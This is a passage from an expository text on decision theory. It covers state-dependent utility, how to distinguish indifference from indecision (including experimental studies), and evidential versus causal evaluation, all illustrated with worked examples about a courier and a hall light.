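where b is positive and a(s) can be any number for each state. An agent with probabilities Q and utilities u' ranks all acts just as an agent with probabilities P and utilities u does. In Jeffrey's theory, a single constant c described all the alternatives. Here the probabilities of non-null states can be anything above zero, as long as all the probabilities add up to 1.

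Savage's theorem still produces a unique answer because it keeps only the one of these representations in which utility does not depend on the state. His axioms guarantee that such a representation exists, but not that it describes the agent correctly. This limitation is easy to overlook when preferences are complete. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) allows the agent to leave some options unranked and represents her by a set of utilities. State-independent preferences do not guarantee that each utility in the set is state-independent, so the paper has to assume this separately.

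### Which currency stays constant

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated the problem with currencies in "State-dependent Utilities" (1990). Baccelli gives a version with two exchange rates in "The Problem of State-Dependent Utility" (2019). Suppose that a euro will buy two dollars in state s1 but only one in state s2, and that a woman is indifferent between receiving $10 if s1 occurs and receiving $10 if s2 occurs. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states concludes that she gives each state probability 1/2.

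But €5 in s1 and €10 in s2 are each worth $10, so she is indifferent between €5 if s1 occurs and €10 if s2 occurs. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both states will infer that 5 × Q(s1) = 10 × Q(s2), and so that she gives s1 probability 2/3. The two observers have seen the same preferences, and Savage's axioms hold whichever currency they use. They disagree only because each assumes that a different currency has the same value in both states.

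Both observers predict the same choices, so anyone who only wants predictions can use the products P(s) × u(x, s) without separating belief from value. But Mr Smith's wife has a reason to want his actual opinion. Suppose he thinks the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A bet that pays £10 if the operation succeeds is then worth twice as much to him as one that pays £10 if it fails. He bets exactly like someone who gives success a probability of 2/3 and values money equally either way. If she asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets using Savage's assumption, she will think the operation safer than he does.

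Baccelli argues that if choices are the only evidence, Ramsey has the same problem as Savage. The swap test cannot detect a condition like the disease that halved the value of every pet. Ramsey's definition excludes such conditions, but only by comparing the same prize with the condition true and with it false, and nobody can choose whether the condition is true. Baccelli seems right that this comparison goes beyond betting behaviour. Still, Ramsey only needs a prize's value not to depend on how a coin or die lands, which is easy to believe, while Savage also assumes that it doesn't depend on whether Mrs Smith dies.

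### Describing the state as part of the outcome

Savage responded by describing outcomes more fully. "£50 and the operation has succeeded" and "£50 and the operation has failed" are then different outcomes, so they can differ in value without violating state-independence. Hot chocolate on a cold day is likewise a different outcome from hot chocolate on a hot day.

Savage requires a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that yields that outcome in every state. One such act would give Mr Smith £50 and a successful operation even if the operation failed. The remedy therefore assumes that he has preferences among self-contradictory acts. Ramsey avoids this because he does not require every prize to be available in every state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015) proposes letting utilities depend on context to solve the problem of constant acts.

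Baccelli also objects that if one can always add the state to the outcome, the remedy removes state-dependence from every case, and a person's preferences can no longer violate the third and fourth axioms. Savage was not satisfied either. In his letter to Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, he called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Asking about hypothetical beliefs

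The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler add a second kind of evidence. The observer begins with ordinary bets, which reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. Mr Smith's bets show that a pound staked on success counts twice as much as a pound staked on failure. The observer then asks him to rank lotteries over combinations such as "£50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states the probability of every combination, so Mr Smith does not have to use his own opinion of how likely the operation is to succeed.

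Suppose his answers show that a pound would be worth half as much to him if his wife died. Then

P(success) / P(failure) = 2 / (1 / 0.5) = 1

and he gives each result probability 1/2. The lotteries also reveal how much he wants his wife to live, which his bets on the operation did not.

This remedy assumes that Mr Smith can replace his actual beliefs with the stated ones, and that, for a given result of the operation, his preferences among the imagined lotteries match his preferences among real bets. It also requires him to compare outcomes he could never choose between. He may prefer "£100 and the operation has succeeded" to "£0 and the operation has failed", but he never has one option that makes his wife's survival certain and another that makes her death certain. According to Baccelli, comparing only lotteries with the same chance of survival would not be enough to identify his beliefs.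 If he would not care about any money after her death, the method can establish that her death is conatively null, but it cannot find the probability he gives it.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use comparisons across states for medical and legal decisions. They let utility depend on both what happened and what would have happened under another decision. A doctor can then treat a death caused by an experimental drug as worse than a death that the drug would have prevented. To obtain a unique utility function, they require the decision-maker to rank combinations of a policy and a state of the world. Some of these rankings correspond to real choices. For example, an official with money for one programme may have to choose between two cities with different populations. But the full ranking also covers policies that no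 real doctor could follow, because they assign treatment according to how each patient would fare with and without it.

### Letting the agent influence the state

An archer who will receive £100 for missing a target has a reason to miss it, so his willingness to take the bet is weak evidence of his confidence in his aim. Economists call this kind of influence over the outcome moral hazard. They usually try to exclude it, but the economist Jacques Drèze saw that it can help to measure belief.

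Suppose that a courier can try the hall switch, which is unreliable. If she leaves it alone, the light is as likely to be on as off. If she tries it, the probability that the light is on rises to 0.8. She tries it when the better prize depends on a lit hall and leaves it alone when the better prize depends on a dark one. Could an observer represent her with different beliefs by multiplying all her utilities by m if the hall is lit and by n if it is dark? To keep the products of probability and utility the same, he has to divide the probabilities by m and n. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in both cases:

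0.5 / m + 0.5 / n = 1

0.8 / m + 0.2 / n = 1

The first equation alone permits m = 0.75 and n = 1.5, which turns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 into 2/3 and 1/3. But with these numbers the left side of the second equation is 1.2. Only m = n = 1 satisfies both.

Baccelli proves more generally that, with any finite number of states, this rescaling is impossible if the agent's influence produces as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that exerting influence does not itself make the agent worse off and that every state always has positive probability. It also assumes that the utility of an outcome in a given state does not depend on the act she has chosen. Baccelli acknowledges that this last assumption is weaker than Savage's but similar in kind, because choices do not establish it either.

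An agent's attempts to influence the state can also reveal her attitude to the state itself. If the courier receives the same prize whether or not the hall is lit, and tries the switch anyway, she presumably prefers it lit.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* develops a related approach, in which the agent receives a signal and then chooses an action and a bet on the action's effects. Her choices can identify the bets that would leave her equally well off whatever the effect, so the observer does not have to assume that money has the same utility under every effect. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) finds from a simple case that influence over states can be compatible with Savage's framework, although decision theorists commonly regard the two as incompatible.

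None of this helps with Mr Smith, who cannot affect the operation. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli shows that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs even when the agent cannot influence events, but only for agents who depart from expected utility. One example is an agent who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set least favourable to that act. Such an agent also evaluates different acts with different probabilities, so the same proof applies.

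### Bradley's conditional prospects

Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) combines Savage's acts with Jeffrey's propositions. The agent ranks propositions such as "it is cold and I drink hot chocolate" alongside conditional prospects such as "if it is cold, I drink hot chocolate". An act is a combination of conditional prospects, one for each state. Its desirability follows the same formula as that of Ramsey's gambles, so an observer can work out her degrees of belief as Ramsey did. Suppose she values drinking hot chocolate when it is cold at 8 and swimming when it is hot at 5. If she ranks "hot chocolate if it is cold, a swim if it is hot" level with something she values at 6.5, then P(cold) = 1/2. Her values for hot chocolate and swimming can depend on the weather to any extent. Bradley proves that a ranking of this kind that satisfies his axioms determines her degrees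 of belief uniquely.

The theory assumes that the woman ranks conditionals as well as facts, and that her degree of belief in "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that this equation cannot hold in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Bradley responds by giving conditionals their own logic, so his remedy depends on accepting that logic. His method also uses comparisons that her choices cannot reveal, since she cannot choose between a cold day with hot chocolate and a hot day with a swim.

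### Betting on something else

Tsakas returns to ordinary bets but places them on a different condition, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease and may recover within a year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery do not reveal her beliefs. He is eligible for a drug trial, and she learns that he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his health is settled, she does not care which he received.

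The observer first considers only the case in which the husband recovers. If she values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between £10 if he had the drug and £15 if he had the placebo, her probability for the drug, given recovery, is 0.6. The value of money after his recovery affects both prizes equally and cancels. Suppose that similar bets give 0.4 for the drug if he remains paralysed. Let r be her overall probability of his recovery. Since she gives the drug probability 0.5,

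0.6 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5

and r = 0.5. Her probability of recovery if he receives the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.4. This is the belief the observer wanted, because it is what she would have believed without the trial.

An earlier method by the economist Jay Lu (2019) also adds a second source of uncertainty, but Tsakas notes that it needs many independent observations of choice, which are not available for a one-off event such as this man's recovery. Tsakas's own method works only if she thinks the drug affects recovery, since otherwise the two conditional probabilities would be equal and the equation would not determine r.

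It also relies on a kind of relative neutrality. She has to be indifferent to the drug once she knows whether her husband has recovered, though before then she may hope very much that he gets it. Her choices do not establish this indifference, but it is much easier to believe than indifference to his recovery. Tsakas argues that an observer can almost always construct a suitable proxy. The drug would not be a suitable proxy if it had side effects that she minded, because she would then care which treatment he had received even after he recovered.

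## Telling indifference from indecision

An agent's choice can leave open whether she has ranked the options at all. Suppose the courier has delivered the parcel and is standing at the far door of the hall, next to the light switch. She can leave the hall lit or dark with no effort either way, and she leaves it lit. She may prefer it lit. She may value the two options exactly equally and have picked one because she had to. Or she may have tried to weigh the wasted electricity against the safety of the next person to come through, and given up.

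*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example of why the difference matters. Three neighbours vote on whether to plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each can name only one project, and Basel and Cora both happen to name the playground, it wins by two votes to one, although the trees would have pleased Anna without making the others worse off. If Basel and Cora can name both projects, and do, the trees win by three votes to two. But if they are undecided, it may be better to postpone the vote and give them more information. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly criticises forced comparisons for treating a choice made in conflict or indifference as a decisive judgment.

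### A small bonus on each side

Savage's test for a tie is to add a small bonus to one option, and the same test can also show that there is no tie. Suppose the building's owner offers the courier 10p to leave the hall lit one evening, and 10p to leave it dark on another. Her choices depend on her attitude to the light.

| Her attitude | 10p for leaving it lit | 10p for leaving it dark |
|---|---|---|
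| Lit and dark are exactly equal | lit | dark |
| Lit is better by more than 10p | lit | lit |
| Dark is better by more than 10p | dark | dark |
| She cannot rank them, even with 10p added to either | lit or dark | lit or dark |

In the last row she has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options is slightly improved. Philosophers check for such a gap with the small-improvement test. If A and B are equally good, a bonus that improves A must also make it better than B. If it doesn't, A and B were not equally good.

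Suppose the courier turns the money down both times, leaving the hall dark when offered 10p to leave it lit, and lit when offered 10p to leave it dark. No complete and transitive ranking allows this. Her first choice would make dark at least as good as "lit and 10p", and therefore better than lit, because the extra 10p is an improvement. By the same reasoning, her second choice would make lit better than dark.

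A gap can be wide or narrow. Suppose the courier sees two reasonable ways of weighing safety against waste. One makes a lit hall worth 30p more to her than a dark one, and the other makes it worth 20p less. She prefers an option only if it is better on both. She will prefer "lit with a bonus" to dark only if the bonus is above 20p, and "dark with a bonus" to lit only if it is above 30p. If 10p is added to either option, she still has no preference, but if 50p is added, she prefers the option with the bonus.

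Taking the money both times is weaker evidence. An undecided courier may use the 10p to settle the choice and so behave exactly like an indifferent one. A courier who prefers a lit hall, but only by 4p, will also take the money both times, although a test with a smaller bonus would reveal her preference. The tester should also check that she prefers "lit and 10p" to plain lit. Some people do not notice very small differences in value, so a penny bonus might not be an improvement for them.

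### Patterns of choice that separate the two attitudes

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, makes Savage's version of this test exact. He distinguishes what an agent would select from what she likes, and assumes only that she always selects an option she likes strictly better. Suppose a shopper always takes the heavier bag of fruit and, when two bags weigh the same, the one with more apples. She takes a bag with 3 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears over one with 2 kg of apples and 3 kg of pears. If someone adds one gram of pears to the second bag, she switches. Danan concludes that she likes the original bags equally and uses the apples to break the tie.

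Her choices alone do not establish this. She might care about apples, but only when the weights are equal, or she might care about nothing and follow the rule from habit. Danan excludes the first possibility by assuming that her tastes are continuous, so that if she strictly prefers one bag to another, she still prefers it after a small enough change to either. He excludes the second by assuming that every bag has others very close to it that she likes better. Given these assumptions, if an arbitrarily small bonus can reverse her choice between two bags, she is indifferent between them. But Danan also assumes that she can compare any two bags. This rules out indecision from the start, so his theorem only distinguishes indifference from preference.

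*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) argues that choices can reveal gaps too. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) explains the definition behind this. An agent who prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them if every third option that is better or worse than one is also better or worse, respectively, than the other. She is undecided if some third option is better or worse than only one of them. For the courier with the gap, "dark and 10p" is better than dark but not better than lit, so she is undecided between lit and dark.

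The difference appears when she chooses from larger menus. Offered lit, dark, and "dark and 10p", an indifferent courier will take only the last. An undecided one might take the last or leave the hall lit, but will never choose plain dark. The undecided courier's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistent choice. She is willing to choose dark when the only alternative is lit, and lit from the menu of three, so the axiom requires her to be willing to choose dark from the menu of three as well. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that she has to be willing to choose dark from a menu only if she would be willing to choose it against each option she might take from that menu. She satisfies this weaker axiom because she would never choose dark over "dark and 10p".

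An observer who sees the courier every evening can apply the same idea to how often she makes each choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a person who chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. She cannot be indifferent both between x and y and between x and z, because she would then be indifferent between y and z. For the courier, x could be a lit hall, y "dark and 10p", and z a dark hall. They warn that variation in choices does not prove a tie. Someone who chooses x over y 99 times in 100 fits the formal definition of indifference, but more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes an old warning by Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

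One limit of the definition is that it counts a gap between two options as indifference if the agent has no third option that separates them. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that adding the definition to a theory of incomplete preferences rules out no pattern of choices, so choices cannot show that the definition is wrong. Eliaz and Ok also assume transitivity, but the people studied in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) had preferences that were both incomplete and intransitive, a combination that the standard models of choice under uncertainty do not yet allow for.

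Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, maintains that sequences of trades can distinguish the two attitudes in behaviour, but one-shot choices cannot. Suppose the courier has agreed to leave the hall dark for 10p. The owner offers to let her leave it lit without payment, and since she prefers neither option, she accepts. He then offers to let her leave it dark, also without payment, and she accepts again. She has lost 10p without making any trade she objected to. If lit and dark had been equal for her, she would have refused the first trade, because the 10p would have made the dark hall better. She could still have switched between lit and dark without payment as often as she liked and lost nothing.

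*The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) shows that this test by trades is equivalent to requiring that two options have the same better and the same worse alternatives, which is also Eliaz and Ok's criterion. The trades also give the agent a reason to know whether she is indifferent or undecided, since she can safely exchange options she is indifferent between without keeping track of past offers. An undecided courier can protect herself by remembering that she gave up "dark and 10p" and refusing anything worse. Some designs for artificial agents combine preferential gaps with a rule of this kind.

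### Experiments on indecision

Gerasimou tested these ideas on 282 people, who chose from 50 menus made up of six pairs of £10 gift cards. They could select as many pairs from a menu as they liked, and some could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu at random, and participants made a final choice from it unless they had selected everything on it, in which case the computer picked for them. Participants who stayed with one of their earlier selections received that pair and kept all their cash. Those who switched to something else lost some of the cash, and those who had put off choosing lost a smaller amount. Participants who were indifferent could therefore safely select everything, but those with a favourite risked getting a different pair.

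Gerasimou then looked for which of three theories came closest to explaining each person's choices. One was ordinary utility maximisation, and the other two allow incomplete preferences. In the first of these two, people select every option that is not worse than another on the menu. In the second, they select the best options if there are any and otherwise put off choosing. Under this last theory, a person offered two pairs of cards selects both if she finds them equally good and neither if she cannot compare them.

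In Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), about 55% of participants were close to one of the three theories. Utility maximisation fitted 33% best, and incomplete preferences fitted 22% best. In an earlier draft with nearly the same totals, 72% of the people whom the theories explained well had at least one tie between different pairs of cards. Nearly two-thirds of those with incomplete preferences showed the predicted difference between indifference and indecision. This is good evidence that both attitudes occur, and that one person can have both, but the choices of almost half the participants fitted none of the theories well. In earlier experiments with real goods, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people generally chose more consistently when they could pay a little to put off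 a decision, as one would expect if forcing undecided people to choose causes some inconsistency.

Gift cards test indecision about tastes. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) studied indecision about beliefs by having 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wanted the same prize, so any difficulty came from judging the shapes. In each of twelve rounds, participants could bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape, or have one of the bets picked at random with probabilities they chose. For each bet, they also stated what chance of winning the prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet. They could give a range instead of a single number, and if the lottery's chance fell within that range, they received either the bet or the lottery at random.

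A person who thinks either shape is equally likely to be larger will answer exactly 50% for both bets and may leave the choice to chance. Someone with complete preferences can also have a reason to randomise. If she is uneasy about not knowing the odds, giving each bet an equal chance guarantees her a 1/2 probability of winning, whichever shape is larger. Halevy and colleagues worked out which answers are compatible with a very general class of such preferences. If a person answers 45% to 55% for both bets and then splits her choice evenly, her preferences are outside that class.

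Participants left the choice between the bets at least partly to chance in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, their answers indicated indifference. In another 38%, a complete preference for hedging could explain their answers, and in the remaining 30% it could not. Halevy and colleagues attribute this last group to incomplete preferences and regard 30% as a lower bound, because an undecided person may happen to give answers that fit a complete ranking.

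The clearest contrast was between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles that were about equally hard to tell apart. Participants bet on the larger square 58% of the time and the larger rectangle 55% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Half of them gave exactly 50% for both bets on the squares, but only 18% did so for the rectangles. The share who gave a range for at least one bet was 32% for the squares and 54% for the rectangles. Two squares differ only in side length, but one rectangle can be taller and the other wider, so participants had to weigh height against width. The courier has the same kind of difficulty weighing safety against waste.

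### Indifference for want of a reason

Georg Henrik von Wright objected in 1962 that Ramsey's method fails to distinguish two attitudes. *El papel de las preferencias en la caracterización de la noción subjetiva* (Spehrs 2021) illustrates the objection with a farmer who would rather have a horse than a cow. He can choose to get a horse if it rains tomorrow and a cow if it does not, or the reverse, and he is indifferent. By Ramsey's swap test, he must think rain exactly as likely as not. But perhaps he has no idea how likely rain is and sees no reason to favour either gamble. In that case, he might still be indifferent if the prizes changed.

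Suppose a horse is worth 10 to him and a cow 6, and let p be his degree of belief in rain. Now make the horse in the second gamble slightly better, so that it is worth 11. If he still has no preference, then

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6p + 11(1 − p)

and p = 5/9 instead of 1/2. The same method has given him two different degrees of belief in the same proposition.

The orthodox reply is that this farmer is not indifferent in the sense Ramsey needs. He has failed the small-improvement test, and Ramsey's axioms exclude him because they require complete preferences. This reply is an adequate defence of the measurement, provided that the observer varies the prizes, but it also means that the method does not apply to anyone without a settled view about the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists deny that rationality requires complete preferences, and most follow Jeffrey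 in requiring only that a person could complete them without breaking the other rules. The farmer could do that in many ways, each with its own probability of rain.

Von Wright also objects that the definition is circular. If the farmer has a reason to be indifferent, it is that he expects rain about half the time, so either gamble, repeated often, would win him about as many horses as the other. His belief about rain comes first, and von Wright concludes that one cannot define the belief by the indifference. Spehrs argues that the same criticism applies to Savage. A theorist who regards preferences as judgments that explain choices can accept that the belief comes first, because one can still measure a cause by its effect. The objection is stronger against a theorist who says that a degree of belief is only a pattern of preferences.

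### Whether equals can replace each other

Ramsey's calculations repeatedly replace one thing with another that the agent ranks equally. The philosopher Adrian Piper doubts that this is legitimate. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper calls indifference "intensional", meaning that it can depend on how the agent thinks of the options as well as what they are. In Piper's example, a person prefers peaches to pears when she expects a 50% chance of a coin landing heads, but is indifferent between them when she expects a 50% chance of rain, because worrying about the weather ruins her appetite. The two conditions are equally probable, but replacing one with the other changes her preference. Piper concludes that Ramsey has not shown that differences in value stay equal when he changes the condition.

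Piper's *The Concept of a Genuine Preference* raises a related question about Jeffrey and Bolker, which is whether indifference is an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation holds between everything and itself, holds in both directions if it holds in one, and is transitive. In the orthodox theory, indifference has all three properties because "at least as good as" is complete and transitive. Anyone who doubts that indifference is an equivalence relation therefore has to doubt either completeness or transitivity.

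The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent regards B as at least as good as A, and C as at least as good as B, but prefers A to C. Starting with A, she should be willing to exchange it for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back. She ends up with A again, less the payment. Broome's general reply to cases like the peaches, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is similar to Savage's remedy for state-dependence. If a setting changes how the agent sees an option, it belongs in the option's description. "A peach while worrying about rain" is then a different option from "a peach", so exchanging one for the other doesn't replace equals with equals. This reply saves the logic, but it also concedes part of what Piper's example was meant to show, since an observer has to find out whether a new condition affects the prizes before using it in place of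 the old one.

### Side-effects that do not break a tie

The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann questions a different kind of replacement. In his *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, two lotteries offer the same small chance of a week in Hawaii. If you don't win the trip, one gives you nothing and the other gives you a free copy of your favourite magazine. Given that you would rather have the magazine than nothing, could you reasonably be indifferent between the lotteries?

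Under the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the answer is no. If you prefer p to q, then for any r and any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1, you must prefer "p with probability λ, otherwise r" to "q with probability λ, otherwise r". Here p is the magazine, q is nothing and r is Hawaii. The orthodox argument for the axiom in this case is that the lottery with the magazine is never worse, and is better whenever you miss the main prize.

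Lehmann answers that people often buy a ticket with only the big prize in mind. He adds a lottery with the same chance of a trip to Paris and otherwise nothing. After long thought, you decide that Paris and Hawaii are equally good, so you are indifferent between the Paris lottery and the plain Hawaii lottery. Independence then implies that you prefer the Hawaii lottery with the magazine to the Paris lottery. It seems odd that a magazine should outweigh your careful deliberation. This is the small-improvement test again, and some theorists take such cases to show that indifference is not transitive. One could also say that you have a preferential gap between the cities. Lehmann keeps completeness and transitivity, and lets you be indifferent among all three lotteries.

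To do this he allows some utilities to be infinitely small compared with others. Let ε be a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number, and let Hawaii be worth 1, the magazine 2ε and nothing ε. For positive utilities, one option is better than another only if the difference between them is more than an infinitely small fraction of the larger. The magazine is better than nothing, since the difference is half the value of the magazine. With a 1% chance of Hawaii, the lotteries are worth

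with the magazine: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2ε = 0.01 + 1.98ε

without it: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × ε = 0.01 + 0.99ε

The difference, 0.99ε, is an infinitely small fraction of either total, so the lotteries are equally good.

Lehmann replaces independence with a weaker axiom, under which mixing p and q with r preserves a preference for p over q unless r "overrides" p. Roughly, r overrides p if, in a lottery between r and p, someone who fails to win r does not care whether she gets p or something worse. Lehmann proves that if p and q are equally good, mixing each with the same r in the same proportion leaves them equally good, but the proof requires that no utility be negative. For example, utilities of 1 + ε and 1 count as equal, but mixing each in equal parts with a utility of −1 gives averages of ε/2 and 0, which do not count as equal.

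A courier with preferences like these could want the hall lit and still ignore the light whenever a punctual delivery is at stake. She differs from someone who ranks deliveries first and uses the light to break ties, because that person satisfies independence and would always take the lit hall if the deliveries were equally good. Lehmann's courier would also accept any side-effect of this infinitely small kind for the slightest increase in the chance of a punctual delivery. That is hard to believe when only a parcel is at stake, but easier in Lehmann's other example, a dying patient who would accept surgery with any chance of success, however small. Lehmann claims only that such preferences are not irrational.

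An agent with preferential gaps may have a different reason to reject independence. Suppose a woman has ten apples and ten oranges, and cannot decide whether an apple is worth two oranges or an orange is worth two apples. One trade would give her three apples for two oranges, and another would give her three oranges for two apples. She has no preference between either trade and keeping what she has. She is then offered a coin toss to decide which trade she makes. On average she would gain half an apple and half an orange, so if she judges by expected value, the toss is better than keeping what she has on both ways of weighing the fruit, even though she prefers neither of its possible results to what she has.

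*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this preference. Under this axiom, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. The paper proves that the axiom conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it presents the conflict as a reason to look for a theory without independence. A defender of independence can reply that the toss improves the agent's prospects however she weighs the fruit, and that she can see this without settling on one weighting.

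## Why indifference in one context does not carry over to another

An agent's overall attitude to a proposition is an average over the circumstances in which it might be true. She can be indifferent overall to whether the hall light is on and still care about it in every particular situation, because averaging can cancel the differences that matter to her. She can also be indifferent to it in every particular situation and still be sorry to hear that it is off, because averaging can produce a difference that exists in none of those situations.

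In Jeffrey's theory, an agent is indifferent to A if she ranks A and not-A equally. She is conditionally indifferent to A, given B, if she ranks "A and B" and "not-A and B" equally. Here B is the context, which must be compatible with both A and not-A. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines conditional preference similarly. Someone prefers a rent of £400 to one of £500, given a certain size and location, if she prefers the cheaper of two flats of that size and location.

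Indifference in one context is common and is little evidence of indifference in others. If nobody uses the hall on Sundays, the courier may be indifferent to the light given that it is Sunday but care about it on every other day. Ethical neutrality in Bradley's sense is the opposite extreme, since it requires indifference to A given every proposition that leaves A open. The argument from disjunctions showed that no contingent proposition meets this requirement for an agent with any interesting preferences. Actual indifference therefore always has limits, which are difficult to find.

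### A light that is good or bad depending on who is there

Suppose a traveller may be asleep on a bench in the hall, and let S be the proposition that someone is asleep there. A light would wake a sleeper. If nobody is asleep, people will be walking through all evening and could trip in the dark. The courier's values are as follows.

| | Someone asleep | Nobody asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | −4 | 4 |
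| Light off | 4 | −4 |

She gives S probability 1/2, whether or not the light is on. Then

des(L) = 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0

des(not-L) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0

So she is indifferent to the light. But she prefers darkness by 8 given that someone is asleep, and the light by 8 given that nobody is, so the light matters to her in both cases.

If she hears snoring and raises P(S) to 0.9, her indifference disappears:

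des(L) = 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 4 = −3.2

des(not-L) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2

Her belief about the bench has changed, but the numbers in the table have not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a more familiar example. You want an invitation to a party until you hear that Bob is going, and you want one again when you hear that there will be free beer. How much you dislike Bob and like beer may not have changed.

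Asking the courier about one proposition at a time would not reveal her concern. Suppose she also thinks the light is as likely to be on as off, and that P(S) is again 1/2. Then des(S) and des(not-S) are both the average of −4 and 4, which is 0, so she is indifferent to S as well as to L. But "L and S" is worth −4 to her, while its denial is worth 4/3, the average of the other three cases in the table, which are equally likely and worth 4, 4 and −4. She would be sorry to hear that the light is on and someone is asleep, although neither fact alone would trouble her.

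An observer could test whether the courier minds about the light by offering her a look at the bench before she decides about the switch. If she does not look, either setting is worth 0 to her. If she does, she can turn the light off for a sleeper and leave it on otherwise, which is worth 4 in both cases. She would therefore give up anything worth less than 4 to look, while a courier who did not mind about the light in either case would give up nothing. This is an instance of the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, in Savage's framework, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) takes this theorem as its starting point. The test is not perfect, since a courier might look out of curiosity, and an observer has to guess which facts to offer her.

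Theorists disagree about how much a change of context can alter the value of a thing. Bradley's reconstruction of Ramsey assumes that the right circumstances could offset any difference in value, an assumption Joyce calls problematic. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* raises a similar objection to Peter Fishburn's conditional decision theory, which relies on acts that can make up for whatever else happens. Such an act would have to leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life on Earth in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity, which no act could do. A change of context can easily make a hall light bad instead of good, but some things may be bad in every context that a person could take seriously.

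### A light that matters only as evidence

Now suppose the courier gets migraines. In the hours before an attack, bright light irritates her slightly. She does not notice this, but it makes her more likely to leave a room dark. Let A be the proposition that she leaves the hall dark tonight, and B that she has a migraine tonight. She values a night with a migraine at −10 and a night without one at 0, whether or not she leaves the hall dark.

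| | Migraine | No migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Hall dark | −10 | 0 |
| Hall lit | −10 | 0 |

She is conditionally indifferent to A given B, and also given not-B. But her degree of belief in a migraine is 0.8 given that she leaves the hall dark, and 0.2 given that she leaves it lit. Jeffrey's formula weights the outcomes by these conditional probabilities:

des(A) = 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

des(not-A) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

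She values a lit hall 6 more than a dark one, although the light makes no difference in either column. The gap comes entirely from what the light indicates about her health. A lit hall was good news in the caretaker example for a similar reason.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates the two things that go into such a ranking. In its example, someone choosing a flat cares about size, location and cost. A flat of 200 square metres would be wonderful if nothing else changed, so that size has a high "subvalue", the amount it contributes while the other attributes stay fixed. But news that she is going to live in such a flat may be unwelcome, because it suggests a high rent and a bad location. Unlike its subvalue, the size's desirability depends on her beliefs. In the migraine case, a dark hall and a lit one have the same subvalue but different desirabilities.

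Both of the courier's attitudes are reasonable. If a colleague reminds her in the evening that she left the hall dark, she has reason to expect a bad night. It is harder to say whether this should influence her while her hand is on the switch.

### Whether to act on the evidence

Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act with the highest desirability, so she should leave the light on. Causal decision theory tells her to consider only what her act would bring about, and leaving the light on would not prevent a migraine. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes the two values side by side for a case in which the agent's act has no influence on the state. With des for Jeffrey's value and U for Savage's expected utility, they are

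des(A) = P(B given A) × des(A and B) + P(not-B given A) × des(A and not-B)

U(A) = P(B) × des(A and B) + P(not-B) × des(A and not-B)

Only the weights differ. Jeffrey's depend on the act, while Savage's are the same for every act. If the courier thinks she is as likely to leave the hall dark as lit, her overall probability of a migraine is 0.5, and

U(dark) = U(lit) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

Both acts are worth −10 × P(B) whatever the value of P(B), so she is indifferent between them on the causal calculation, as she already was within each column.

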